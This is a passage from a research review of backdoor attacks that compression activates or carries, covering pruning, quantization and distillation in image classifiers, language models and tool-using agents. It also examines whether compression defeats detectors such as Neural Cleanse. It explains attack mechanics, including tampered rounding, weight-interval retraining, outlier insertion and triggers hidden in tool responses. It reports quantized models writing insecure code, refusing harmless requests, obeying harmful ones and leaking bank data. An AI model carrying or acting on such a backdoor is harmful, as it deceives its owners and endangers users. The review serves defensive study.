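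Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned networks on clean images equal to 10% of the training data, and the backdoors still succeeded at least 99.7% of the time. Fine-tuning did remove the backdoor in Hong and colleagues' experiments, but they fine-tuned before compression. The timing probably explains much of the difference. Fine-tuning before compression can disturb the arrangement of weights that the attacker needs, whereas after compression the backdoor is already active and training on clean images does little to change the network's response to the trigger. Guo and colleagues did not test fine-tuning before pruning.

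The choice of software can also restrict the attack. PyTorch's own 2:4 tool prunes only fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output, and many image classifiers have only one such layer. Guo and colleagues had to replace it with three to make room to hide the backdoor. The success rate after pruning was then again at least 99.7%. However, the unusual design might make a careful owner suspicious.

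### What a student inherits from its teacher

A student normally trains on clean images, so its training never includes the teacher's response to the trigger. Most ordinary backdoors therefore do not survive distillation on clean data.

In *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues built teacher models that were unaffected by a trigger but whose distilled students responded to it. Their attack, SCAR, simulates distillation with a stand-in student and adjusts the teacher until the trigger works on the stand-in but not on the teacher. The attacker doesn't need to know the real student's design or the distillation method.

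On CIFAR-10, a ResNet50 teacher assigned 1.5% of images with the trigger to the attacker's class. Its students did so for 77% to 99.9% of them, across three student designs and three distillation methods. The attack was weaker on larger photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, where the students' rates ranged from 53% to 92%. If these students have backdoors, clean training data and a teacher that passes a backdoor test do not guarantee a student without one.

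The attack depended on the choice of trigger. Chen and colleagues calculated a faint pattern in advance, spread over the whole image, to push both a clean teacher and its clean student towards the attacker's class. When they used a white square instead, the attack's success rates on the students fell to about 1% to 2%.

Their explanation is that distillation transfers the teacher's knowledge incompletely. Let Z be the features that the teacher uses for its ordinary task, A the information about the trigger that is tied up with those features, and B the rest of the information about the trigger. The teacher has all three. The student receives only Z and A, because clean images reveal nothing about B. The two models then differ in how much they reveal about the answer Y to an image with the trigger:

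I(Z, A, B; Y) − I(Z, A; Y) = I(B; Y | Z, A) ≥ 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Chen and colleagues suggest that B contains the teacher's protection against the trigger, so the student inherits the weakness without the protection. The formula doesn't establish this, because it follows from the assumption that B does not reach the student and would hold even if B were useless or empty.

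Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, propose a simpler explanation. They suspect that the trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes honestly trained networks misclassify most images. SCAR would then mainly train the teacher to resist the pattern. The student would not learn that resistance, so it would be as vulnerable as any other network trained on similar images. If they are right, the teacher contains no backdoor to pass on, and an honest teacher would also produce a vulnerable student.

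They found direct evidence for this in an older attack, ADBA, which plants a backdoor that is active in the teacher and survives distillation. In networks with no backdoor, ADBA's trigger alone succeeded on 85% to 97% of CIFAR-10 images. For SCAR the evidence is mixed. Without the stand-in student, the attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time on MobileNetV2 students, which fits Wang and Zhao's account. On EfficientViT students, its success rate fell from 77–90% to 5–54%, so the simulated distillation contributes something.

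Testing the trigger on honest students would help settle the question. Chen and colleagues list a success rate of exactly zero for every honest model, but they probably did not measure it, because models with 85% to 94% accuracy would misclassify a few images as the attacker's class even without a trigger.

Wang and Zhao also showed that a genuine backdoor can pass through clean distillation. Their trigger succeeded no more than about 5% of the time on CIFAR-10 networks without the backdoor, but 99.97% of the time on their backdoored ResNet34 teacher and between 61% and 99.9% on its students. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a clean teacher very gently. They think this ties the backdoor to the features the teacher uses for ordinary images, so the teacher's outputs on clean images carry traces of the backdoor that the student picks up. However, the backdoor is fully active in the teacher,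 where a test could find it. There is therefore less evidence for a genuine backdoor that stays dormant until distillation than for one that pruning or rounding activates.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) takes the stricter view that a backdoor passes through clean data only if its trigger occurs naturally in that data. Wang and Zhao's results count against this as a general rule for images, but it fits the evidence from language models better. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that earlier backdoors in language models mostly failed to reach students, probably because their triggers were rare in the distillation text. Backdoors did reach students when their triggers were designed around text the owner was likely to use. The attacker needed to know something about that text, though knowing its general subject area could be enough.

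### When the original model is clean

The distillation data can also carry the backdoor by itself. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes an attack in which the teacher is clean and stays unchanged. The attacker adds images that contain the trigger and alters them so that the teacher assigns them to the attacker's chosen class. The student learns from the teacher's outputs to associate the trigger with that class. An owner who trusts the student because the teacher is clean would miss the backdoor. The attack still worked when 10% of the data was poisoned.

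When both the teacher and the data are compromised, the student may learn the backdoor mainly from the data. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) compared students of backdoored language models with reference students that learned from the poisoned data without the backdoored teacher. The reference students learned the backdoor almost as well with Llama and Gemma models, but the teacher was essential with Qwen, whose student was the smallest. Replacing a suspect teacher may therefore do little to keep the backdoor out of the student if the owner keeps the same data.

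Whoever prunes or quantizes a model can similarly use that step to plant a backdoor. In *RIBAC* (2022), Phan, Shi and colleagues study an attacker who produces the pruned model and chooses the trigger, the remaining weights and the pattern of removals together. The attacker wants a small network that is accurate on clean images and responds to a barely visible trigger. Because the attacker delivers the finished network, they don't need to keep a full-size version harmless or guess how somebody else will prune it.

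QuRA, an attack from *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2026), requires even less. The attacker doesn't poison training data or retrain the model, and only chooses whether to round certain weights up or down. Suppose a trigger reaches 60 weights of 0.04 and 60 of −0.04, and the rounding step is 0.1.

| Weights | Sum before rounding | Sum after honest rounding | Sum after tampered rounding |
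|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 0.04 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 60 of −0.04 | −2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 120 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 |

Ordinary rounding moves every weight to zero, the nearest grid point. The tampered tool instead moves the positive weights up to 0.1, so the trigger adds 6.0 to the score. Every weight still lands on one of the two grid points next to its original value, so the file looks like a normal quantized model. Some legitimate tools also round away from the nearest point to reduce the error in a layer's output, so this kind of rounding isn't proof of tampering. The QuRA attack succeeded close to 100% of the time in most experiments, with little loss of clean accuracy.

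QuRA shows that a routine conversion can add a backdoor to a clean model. Even a perfect detector would find nothing in the original, because the backdoor does not exist until someone quantizes the model with the tampered tool. An investigator can test for this by quantizing the original again with an untampered tool. Unlike a compression-activated backdoor, QuRA's would not reappear, which would point to the tampered tool and clear the model's provider.

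## Quantized and pruned language models

Compression-activated backdoors matter more for language models because people often run these models in compressed form. A developer publishes one checkpoint (a file of trained weights), but many users lack the memory to run it at 16 bits. Some compress it themselves by changing a software setting, and others download a copy that a stranger has already compressed. Safety tests on the published checkpoint therefore don't cover the model these users run.

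Hugging Face (2026), which runs the best-known public model repository, counted more than 2 million public models in its spring report on open-source AI. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue (2026), reported in May that 176,000 of the site's models were in GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on personal computers. Users added about 9,200 a month in March and April, up from about 5,100 a month over the previous five months. GGUF files can also hold unquantized weights, and quantized models come in other formats, so 176,000 is only a rough count of quantized models.

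People with no connection to the original developer do much of the compressing. According to Hugging Face, individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute models now influence a meaningful share of the models ordinary users can run. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes a later Hugging Face report that ranks Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized models, as the third-largest source of derivative models, after Qwen and Google.

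The attacks described below are all demonstrations by researchers. *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) presents one of the most recent and does not claim that any public model is poisoned.

### Quantization as the trigger

The image classifiers in earlier sections misbehaved only after someone had compressed them, and only on images that contained the trigger. Most attacks on language models do not need a trigger in the prompt. Once a user quantizes the model, it misbehaves on ordinary prompts. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such attacks as backdoors in which quantization itself is the trigger. The attack success rate is then the share of ordinary prompts on which the compressed model does what the attacker wants.

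Making a model misbehave on ordinary inputs once it is quantized would make little sense for an image classifier, because nobody would keep one that labelled every picture "airplane". But a language model can write working code with a security hole in it, or mention a brand in an otherwise good answer, and still seem useful. The attack also doesn't require a special phrase in the prompt, but anyone who tests the quantized copy on ordinary prompts might notice the misbehavior.

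### Room to move inside an interval

Quantization with a step of 0.1 stores every weight from 0.25 up to 0.35 as 0.3, so a weight of 0.31 can fall to 0.26 or rise to 0.34 without changing the quantized model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) used this freedom in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* to extend Ma and colleagues' two-stage attack from image classifiers to language models. As before, the attacker retrains the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every weight inside its interval. For example, if retraining would move the weight of 0.31 to 0.38, the attacker caps it at 0.35, the upper end of its interval.

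They targeted three simple formats: LLM.int8(), which uses 8 bits, and NF4 and FP4, which use 4 bits and space their values unevenly. Each format divides the weights into blocks and scales every block by its largest weight, s. If a, b and c are three neighbouring values on the format's grid, a weight w stored as s × b can move within these limits:

s × (a + b) / 2 < w < s × (b + c) / 2

With s = 1 and grid values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the limits are 0.25 and 0.35, as in the example. The largest weight in each block has to stay fixed, because changing it would change the scale for the whole block.

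The attack can work in several formats with a single model if each weight stays within the overlap of the formats' intervals. A format with a step of 0.08 would store 0.31 as 0.32, along with every other value between 0.28 and 0.36. This interval overlaps the first from 0.28 to 0.35, so a user who chose either format would get the harmful version.

The limits guarantee that the quantized model stays the same, but only experiments can show whether a well-behaved full-precision model exists within them. After a code-writing model with 1 billion parameters was retrained within the limits, its full-precision version scored at least 53 percentage points higher on code security than its quantized versions. When Egashira and colleagues removed the limits, the gap disappeared because retraining also repaired the quantized versions. Enforcing the limits added 18 minutes to a retraining run of just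 over an hour.

An 8-bit format leaves much less room to adjust the weights than a 4-bit one. *Mind the Gap* reports that in a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the average interval was 0.0070 wide for NF4 and 0.0007 for LLM.int8(). The full-precision model still produced secure code 88% of the time after retraining within the 8-bit limits, compared with 83% within the NF4 limits. The narrower intervals were wide enough probably because small changes across billions of weights can add up, as aligned rounding errors do.

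### Insecure code, refusals and advertisements

In the 2024 experiments, the attacker fine-tunes and publishes the model and can study the public quantization methods, but cannot alter the software or choose the user's format. Egashira and colleagues tested three harmful behaviours: writing Python code with security vulnerabilities, refusing harmless requests with a plausible excuse, and mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the percentage of outputs that showed each behaviour. For the quantized models, it gives the range across the three formats.

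| Behaviour and model | Original model | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, StarCoder 1B | 35.9 | 20.2 | 73.4–76.5 |
| Insecure code, StarCoder 3B | 29.5 | 17.4 | 92.8–97.2 |
| Insecure code, StarCoder 7B | 21.9 | 22.9 | 80.7–87.3 |
| Insecure code, Phi-2 | 21.8 | 2.0 | 77.8–82.1 |
| Refusals, Phi-2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 23.4–29.3 |
| Refusals, Gemma 2B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9–39.1 |
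| Brand mentions, Phi-2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 35.7–45.3 |
| Brand mentions, Gemma 2B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 65.9–74.7 |

At full precision, three of the four code-writing models were safer than the originals, which could attract users who care about security. Tests of general knowledge and coding ability mostly did not reveal the attack either. Gemma 2B was an exception. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 41.8% to about 36%. A Gemma model fine-tuned without the attack scored 38.7%, so the attack probably accounts for less than half of that loss.

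The developer's safety training did not prevent the attack on Phi-3-mini. The brand appeared in 0.3% of the model's answers at full precision and in 47% to 72% after quantization.

The attack opened a wider gap in Phi-2 than in the smallest StarCoder. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to Phi-2's larger weights, which make the quantization intervals almost twice as wide. Keeping a model's weights small during training might therefore make it harder to attack, but this explanation is based on only two models.

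### The more complex GGUF formats

The three formats in the 2024 paper are easy to analyse, but many people use GGUF's "k-quants", which llama.cpp and Ollama support. These formats store weights with about 2 to 6 bits. For each small group of weights, they search for the scale and offset that give the smallest rounding error, rather than taking the scale from the largest weight. Changing one weight can therefore change how its neighbours round, so an attacker can't work out an exact interval for each weight.

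*Mind the Gap* showed that exact intervals are unnecessary. Its attack lets a weight move only between its original value and its stored value. For instance, a weight of 0.27 stored as 0.30 can move anywhere between the two, which brings it closer to its stored value. On the simpler formats, where both can be calculated, these intervals were three to four times narrower than the exact ones. They keep most stored weights unchanged, but this is not guaranteed.

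The attacker is in the same position as before, except that an honest third party typically does the quantizing. This person downloads the full-precision model, converts it to several GGUF formats and uploads the results, unknowingly spreading the harmful versions.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. At full precision, at least 99.7% of the attacked models' code was secure, compared with 71.5% of the original model's. After quantization, between 13.5% and 20% of the code was secure when the attacker targeted one format, and between 11% and 44% when a single model targeted nine. Brand mentions rose from less than 1% to between 49% and 87% with one target format, and to between 24% and 86% with nine. The attack therefore still works when the attacker doesn't know which format people will use, though less reliably.

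Refusals were less common, at 21% to 32%, which may reflect the training data more than any limit on quantization attacks. Egashira and colleagues later found that many examples in the dataset used for these tests did not teach a model to refuse. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) changed the training objective and reported a refusal rate of 86%.

The GGUF attack could also undo safety training. After 4-bit quantization, four small chat models that had been attacked complied with 75% to 94% of harmful requests, compared with 6% to 20% for the originals. At full precision, the two attacked Llama models complied less often than the originals, and one refused every harmful request in the test.

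The same method worked only partly on two other formats, HQQ and GPTQ. In a small Qwen model, quantization cut the share of secure code from 88% to 13% with HQQ and from 96% to 43% with GPTQ, but the brand appeared in little more than 1% of answers in either format.

### Pruning a downloaded model

Pruning can also activate a harmful behaviour hidden in a language model. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, attacked models that users prune with the three methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They put the behaviour in weights that pruning would probably keep and cancelled it with a small share of the weights that pruning would probably remove, as Guo and colleagues later did with image classifiers.

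The three methods rank weights differently. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers the inputs that each weight multiplies, which it measures on sample text:

score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the overall size of the inputs to weight w across the sample. A weight of 0.2 with inputs of size 10 scores 2.0 and outranks a weight of 0.5 with inputs of size 3, which scores 1.5. SparseGPT uses a related score but also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes.

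The attacker doesn't know which pruning method, pruning rate or sample text the user will choose, but this matters less because these choices produce similar rankings. In most tests, pruning removed more than 99% of the weights that were hiding the behaviour.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with ranges across Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The percentages in the headings are the share of weights removed.

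| Behaviour | Full model | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 2.0–9.3 | 92.3–95.7 | 80.7–93.0 | 36.0–89.3 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.5–2.1 | 92.7–95.5 | 97.2–98.4 | 67.8–98.7 |
| Mentioning the brand | 0.1–0.9 | 61.5–94.3 | 96.6–99.5 | 34.0–62.1 |

The full models misbehaved about as rarely as the originals, and their average scores on five standard benchmarks changed by at most about 3 points. The high refusal rates don't show that pruning is a stronger trigger than quantization, because these experiments used a new dataset with clearer refusals.

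SparseGPT was much harder to exploit. After it pruned the attacked Llama model in the 2:4 pattern, the model complied with 19.3% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% for an unattacked Llama pruned the same way. The attack therefore had practically no effect here, likely because SparseGPT's adjustments restore some of what the removed weights were doing, including hiding the behaviour. Pruning alone can also weaken safety training, since it raised the unattacked model's compliance from 7.3% to 18.7%. Any rise after pruning should therefore be compared with the rise in an unattacked model.

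### Outliers that erase part of a model

Interval attacks work best when the attacker can predict how each weight will round. Formats such as GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to reduce quantization error, make the rounding harder to predict. In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) worked around this by adding a few very large weights, or outliers.

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.7 and the format has 4 bits, so the step is 0.1. If an attacker adds a weight of 7.0, the step becomes 1.0 and every weight smaller than 0.5 rounds to zero. The attacker can then rely on most of the block becoming zero, without having to predict the value each weight rounds to.

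This makes quantization act like pruning in a part of the model the attacker has chosen. According to *ReQOR* (2026), which proposes a repair for such models, most of the model learns the harmful behaviour, while one component, which contains the outliers, learns to suppress it. At full precision, this component suppresses the behaviour and the model seems harmless, but quantization rounds most of the component's weights to zero and the behaviour appears.

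Zhan and colleagues report high success rates with AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's "I-quants", on which earlier attacks had failed. A more complex format is therefore not a defence in itself. As before, the attacker only has to prepare and publish the full-precision model. The outliers may be easier to find by inspecting the weights than the small changes of an interval attack, but finding one would not prove tampering, because some untampered models also contain unusually large weights.

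### Agents that act on the output

An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a calendar, a database or a payment system. It uses a tool by writing a structured command, which other software runs, often without a person checking it first. A backdoor in an agent can therefore cause harm directly, whereas a person usually reads insecure code or a bad answer before it has any effect.

Liu and Yan first applied the 2024 method to a Qwen3.5 agent with 4 billion parameters. It worked by the usual measure, since the attack's success rate was zero at full precision and between 93% and 100% after quantization. But the quantized agent was almost useless. On ordinary requests that called for one command, it wrote about five, and only 31% of its commands were exactly right. Software would reject much of this output, and an owner would soon notice that the agent was broken.

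They trace the failure to the first stage of training, which changes every layer of the network. This does little harm to ordinary prose, where many wordings are acceptable, but commands must follow an exact format, and the ability to produce that format seems to depend on a limited group of layers. Training the model on correct commands in the second stage did not repair the damage. Their own attack, AgentQ, makes smaller changes and does not alter the layers that matter most for formatting. Under this attack, 73% of the quantized agent's commands were exactly right.

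AgentQ restores the trigger, which most attacks on language models had dropped. The agent misbehaves only if it has been quantized and its input contains a trigger phrase. Liu and Yan tested six models from two families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. None of the models responded to the trigger at full precision.

| Harmful behaviour | Success rate at full precision | Highest success rate after quantization, across models |
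|---|---|---|
| Choosing the attacker's tool | 0% | 82–100% |
| Inserting the attacker's text into a command | 0% | 87–100% |
| Recommending the attacker's travel company | 0% | 76–100% |

For each model and task, the table shows the highest rate among LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, so the rate might be lower with the other two. The models kept at least 86% of their original performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of the 18 combinations. In the other three they kept 71% to 78%, a loss that a careful owner might notice.

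The attacker has to control more than in the earlier attacks, because the trigger must reach the agent and the agent must have access to a tool that the attacker has planned for. Liu and Yan argue that neither condition is difficult to meet, since many companies connect agents to similar logging tools and the trigger can arrive in material that the agent reads while working. When Liu and Yan placed the trigger in a tool's response, a quantized 9-billion-parameter agent misbehaved in all 30 trials. The same agent at full precision misbehaved in none, and the quantized agent did not misbehave when the response lacked the trigger.

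In a simulated banking task, trigger text in a payment memo led the quantized agent to copy private account information into an outgoing transaction in every trial. The agent never did so in 100 trials when the trigger was absent or the model ran at full precision.

AgentQ still depends on the quantization format. In a small additional test, it succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ, which rounds each weight independently, but never with GPTQ, where the rounding of one weight depends on its neighbours. The outlier attack does work with GPTQ, but *Widening the Gap* did not test it on an agent that must keep writing valid commands.

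AgentQ also weakens the simplest check on a quantized model, which is to try ordinary prompts. A few hundred of them would repeatedly produce the brand name or the refusals in one of the quantized models from 2024. The same prompts would not make an AgentQ agent choose the attacker's tool, since Liu and Yan recorded no false alarms for that behaviour in any model or format. An owner would have to test the quantized agent with the trigger, or something close to it, to expose the backdoor.

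## The view that compression makes backdoors harder to detect

Besides activating a dormant backdoor, compression might hide an ordinary one by making detection tools fail. Pandey and Ye argue this most directly, with evidence from a single tool, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger.

### How Neural Cleanse reconstructs a trigger

Making a network label every image "airplane" normally takes a large change to each image. In a backdoored network, a small patch is enough. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, built a detector on this difference. It needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but no poisoned data. The method has three steps:

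1. Pick a class k and search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign nearly all clean images to it.
2. Repeat the search for every other class.
3. Check whether any class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

The search adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it). The altered image x′ is then:

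x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search looks for the m and Δ that minimise this sum over the clean images:

ℓ(k, f(x′)) + λ × |m|

The first term is large when the model does not assign x′ to class k. In the second term, |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets the penalty for a large pattern. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the model assigns more than 99% of the images with the pattern to class k.

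Step 3 uses an outlier test:

Anomaly index = |size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90 and the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 10 and 20, so the MAD is 10. The smallest pattern has an index of 75 / 14.8, or about 5.1. The method treats an unusually small pattern with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

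In the original tests, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2. In a traffic-sign model, the search reconstructed a 16-pixel square trigger as a pattern of size 14.7 in the same corner. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method wrongly flagged 23 classes along with the real target.

### Why the search needs a gradient

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, so the search has to set 1,024 mask values and 3,072 colour values. Testing a small change to each value separately would take thousands of runs of the network for every step. The search instead uses the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each value. Software calculates the whole gradient in a single pass backwards from the output, multiplying the rates of change of successive layers.

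Rounding can break this chain. Both 2.30 and 2.31 round to 2, so a small change to the number has no effect and the rate of change is zero. Multiplying the rest of the chain by zero gives zero.

Rounding the weights does not cause this problem, because the search changes only the image. If a layer multiplies an activation a by a weight of 0.23, its output changes by 0.23 for each unit of change in a. Rounding the weight to 0.20 changes that rate to 0.20, which is still usable, but rounding the activation makes the rate zero. Neural Cleanse should therefore still have a gradient when only the weights are quantized, but lose it when the activations are quantized too, unless the software supplies a substitute gradient.

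In *TRGE*, Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) observed that quantization hardly weakened backdoors but caused methods that reconstruct triggers to fail, which they attributed to rounding blocking the gradient. Their method estimates the missing gradient, and it detected backdoors in quantized models trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. A common estimate of this kind treats rounding as if it left the number unchanged, but only while calculating the gradient. If an estimate is enough to restore detection, then quantization disabled the usual way of searching for the backdoor without erasing the evidence of it.

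### Ten tests at each precision

Pandey and Ye trained two ResNet18 classifiers with the white-square backdoor, one on CIFAR-10 and one on 43 classes of German traffic signs. They tried five methods on each:

- Neural Cleanse.
- Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which look for images whose internal activations stand apart from the others in their class.
- STRIP, which blends an input with other images and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously constant.
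- Fine-Pruning, normally a repair method, which they adapted to flag models with too many neurons that stay inactive on clean images.

| Data and precision | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Neural Cleanse | Other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | Detected | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 90.8 | 99.8 | Missed | All missed |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 52.7 | 91.0 | Missed | All missed |
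| Traffic signs, 32 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | Detected | All missed |
| Traffic signs, 8 bits | 96.0 | 99.4 | Missed | All missed |
| Traffic signs, 4 bits | 95.6 | 99.3 | Detected | All missed |

Neural Cleanse's two detections thus disappeared at 8 bits, and one returned at 4.

In the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a pattern of size 215.6 for the attacker's class, compared with a median of 282.1. In the 8-bit model, the size was 27.9 for every class, so the method failed because there was no outlier to find. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights turns the smooth surface being searched into steps and plateaus, where the search gets stuck at the same poor solution for every class.

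This explanation is doubtful, since rounding the weights does not by itself remove the gradient that Neural Cleanse uses. The 4-bit test also counts against it. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights of every convolutional and fully connected layer far more coarsely in that test, but ran the calculations in floating point, which kept the gradient available. Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, but that model had lost 38 percentage points of clean accuracy, so few owners would deploy it.

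### A single rounded layer

PyTorch's documentation points to a simpler explanation. Pandey and Ye made their 8-bit models with quantize_dynamic, which stores weights as 8-bit integers and rounds activations while the model runs. According to PyTorch's *quantize_dynamic*, the function converts only fully connected and recurrent layers by default, and ResNet18 has no recurrent layers. The coverage table in PyTorch's general guide, *Quantization*, lists convolutions as unsupported in this mode.

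In Debian's *quantization_mappings.py*, a copy of the relevant PyTorch file, the lines for convolutions are disabled because of poor numerical accuracy, according to a comment in the code. Requesting convolutions explicitly does not seem to help. In *How could I quantize models recursively*, a question on PyTorch's forum, a user did so when converting a ResNet50 and found that only the last layer had changed.

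ResNet18 consists almost entirely of convolutions. Its only fully connected layer is the last one, which for ten classes has 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights, about 0.05%. Pandey and Ye don't mention changing the default, so their "8-bit" models were probably full-precision networks with a quantized last layer.

That would explain why clean accuracy and attack success stayed the same to the first decimal place. The match does not prove it, because rounding a whole network to 8 bits often reduces accuracy very little too. The identical pattern sizes are stronger evidence. The PyTorch guide warns that "only the forward pass is supported for quantized operators", so the software can run a quantized layer but cannot calculate a gradient through it. Everything the network computes passes through the last layer, so quantizing that layer alone prevents the search from getting gradients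 from the model's output.

The search would then minimise only the second term of its formula, λ × |m|, which penalises large masks and does not depend on the class. If every search starts from the same mask, they all shrink it to the same size, whether or not the class has a backdoor.

Pandey and Ye write that the shared solution still sends images to the chosen class, but they give no success rates for the patterns, which would be a quick check. If the patterns of size 27.9 have no effect, the search never received a signal from the model. There is already some reason to suspect this, because the two versions of the network are almost the same. A pattern that small should also have worked at full precision, where the search found nothing below 215.6 for the attacker's class.

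The full-precision result also has a weakness, because the reconstructed trigger was many times larger than the real 9-pixel one, even allowing for three colours per pixel. Wang and colleagues had recovered patterns close to the true size from similar backdoors. Pandey and Ye kept λ fixed instead of adjusting it, which may have left the patterns larger than necessary. Neural Cleanse identified the right class, but by a much narrower margin than a properly reconstructed trigger would have given.

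### Four methods that had nothing to find

The other four methods missed both backdoors before any quantization, so their results at 8 bits cannot show that quantization made them less effective. Pandey and Ye attribute the failures before quantization to using standard settings without tuning. Another possible cause is that their procedure gives every method only clean images.

Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures were designed to inspect training data that may contain poisoned images. A set of clean images has no poisoned group to separate from the rest. Both methods also use the activations just before the last layer. If quantization changed only the last layer, those activations were essentially the same at 8 bits as at 32, and the results could hardly have differed.

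STRIP has a similar problem, since it is meant to catch inputs containing the trigger while the model is in use. Pandey and Ye's version measures how varied the model's answers are for each blended image and sets a threshold that 5% of clean images fall below. It then flags the model if more than 5% of the held-back images fall below that threshold. If those images are also clean, about 5% of them will fall below it with or without a backdoor, so whether the model is flagged depends on chance.

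Pandey and Ye suggest that quantization could blur the differences that clustering relies on and shift the statistics behind STRIP's threshold. Both effects are possible, but these experiments could not have revealed them. The study covers one trigger, one type of network and, apparently, one backdoored model per dataset, and it does not report how often the methods flag clean models. The evidence for a loss of detection is therefore two models that Neural Cleanse identified at full precision and missed after a conversion that probably removed the gradient it needs.

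### Detectors on fully quantized models

Ma and colleagues provide a better test, although they were mainly interested in their own attack. The attack's first stage produces a full-precision model with an active backdoor, and the finished attack yields nearly the same network in 8-bit form. Comparing the two shows roughly how quantization affects detection. The table gives Neural Cleanse's anomaly index for the six model pairs that have both values. An index above 2 counts as a detection.

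| Network and data | Active backdoor, 32 bits | Active backdoor, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, digits | 4.6 | 2.72 |
| ResNet18, digits | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| ResNet50, digits | 20.7 | 0.91 |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 3.23 | 1.01 |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 3.21 | 3.25 |
| ResNet50, traffic signs | 1.24 | 1.09 |

Neural Cleanse found the backdoor at both precisions in two pairs, at neither in two others, and only at full precision in the remaining two. In one of those last two pairs, the ResNet50 for digits, it also wrongly flagged three classes that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it detected the 8-bit backdoors in VGG16 and ResNet18 but not in ResNet50. In total, it detected backdoors in four of the nine quantized models. The paper's text also gives a total of four but lists a partly different set of models, so the individual results are less reliable than the total.

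These results are consistent with some loss of detection at 8 bits, but not with the complete failure that Pandey and Ye report. Ma and colleagues attribute the missed backdoors to Neural Cleanse's general instability, which would also explain why it missed backdoors at full precision. Neural Cleanse did detect the backdoor in a model converted with PyTorch Mobile, with scores of 2.57 for the desktop version and 3.32 for the phone version.

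STRIP, which needs no gradient, also worked on the quantized models. Unlike Pandey and Ye, Ma and colleagues tested it on images containing the trigger. The quantized models' predictions for those images varied much less than their predictions for clean ones, as in the full-precision model with the active backdoor.

Two other detectors failed on the quantized models. One of them, ABS, changes the value of one neuron at a time and looks for neurons with an outsized effect on the output. Ma and colleagues suggest that 8-bit activations, which can take only 256 values, make unaffected neurons look compromised. But ABS also missed the active backdoors at full precision. It is designed for backdoors carried by one or a few neurons. Ma and colleagues, who poisoned 1.5% of the training data, found that backdoors take this form only when the attacker poisons a very large share, such as 50%.

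The other was Meta Neural Trojan Detection, the classifier that Tian and colleagues used. It classifies a network by its outputs, and quantization changes their range, which could cause errors. Its accuracy on quantized models in these tests was 50%, no better than guessing, but Ma and colleagues found it unreliable on ordinary full-precision backdoors too. It did much better in Tian and colleagues' tests, so its settings may have been part of the problem. Neither detector's failure is good evidence that quantization hides a backdoor.

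Pandey and Ye describe a later evaluation led by Ma, *Towards Robustness Evaluation of Backdoor Defense on Quantized Deep Learning Models* (2024), as a preliminary study of four defences that performed worse under quantization. This supports the view that compression can make detection harder, but the lower scores could come from a missing gradient, unsuitable thresholds or a real loss of evidence, which have different remedies.

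Slow software also hinders an owner who has only the compressed file. When Ma and colleagues ran an 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model on a desktop computer, each image took about 6 seconds because the processor was not suited to the model's integer arithmetic. At that speed, one pass through 50,000 images would have taken 83 hours. They built an emulator that reproduces the integer calculations in floating point, which cut the time for a full pass to about 2 minutes.

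Attackers also have more reliable ways to avoid detection than hoping the owner compresses the model. Ma and colleagues trained a backdoor that responds to the trigger only on images from one class. Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on images from every class, so it missed this backdoor, giving the model an index of 0.97 at full precision and 0.96 at 8 bits. The other three detectors also failed at both precisions, while the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

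## The view that compression removes backdoors

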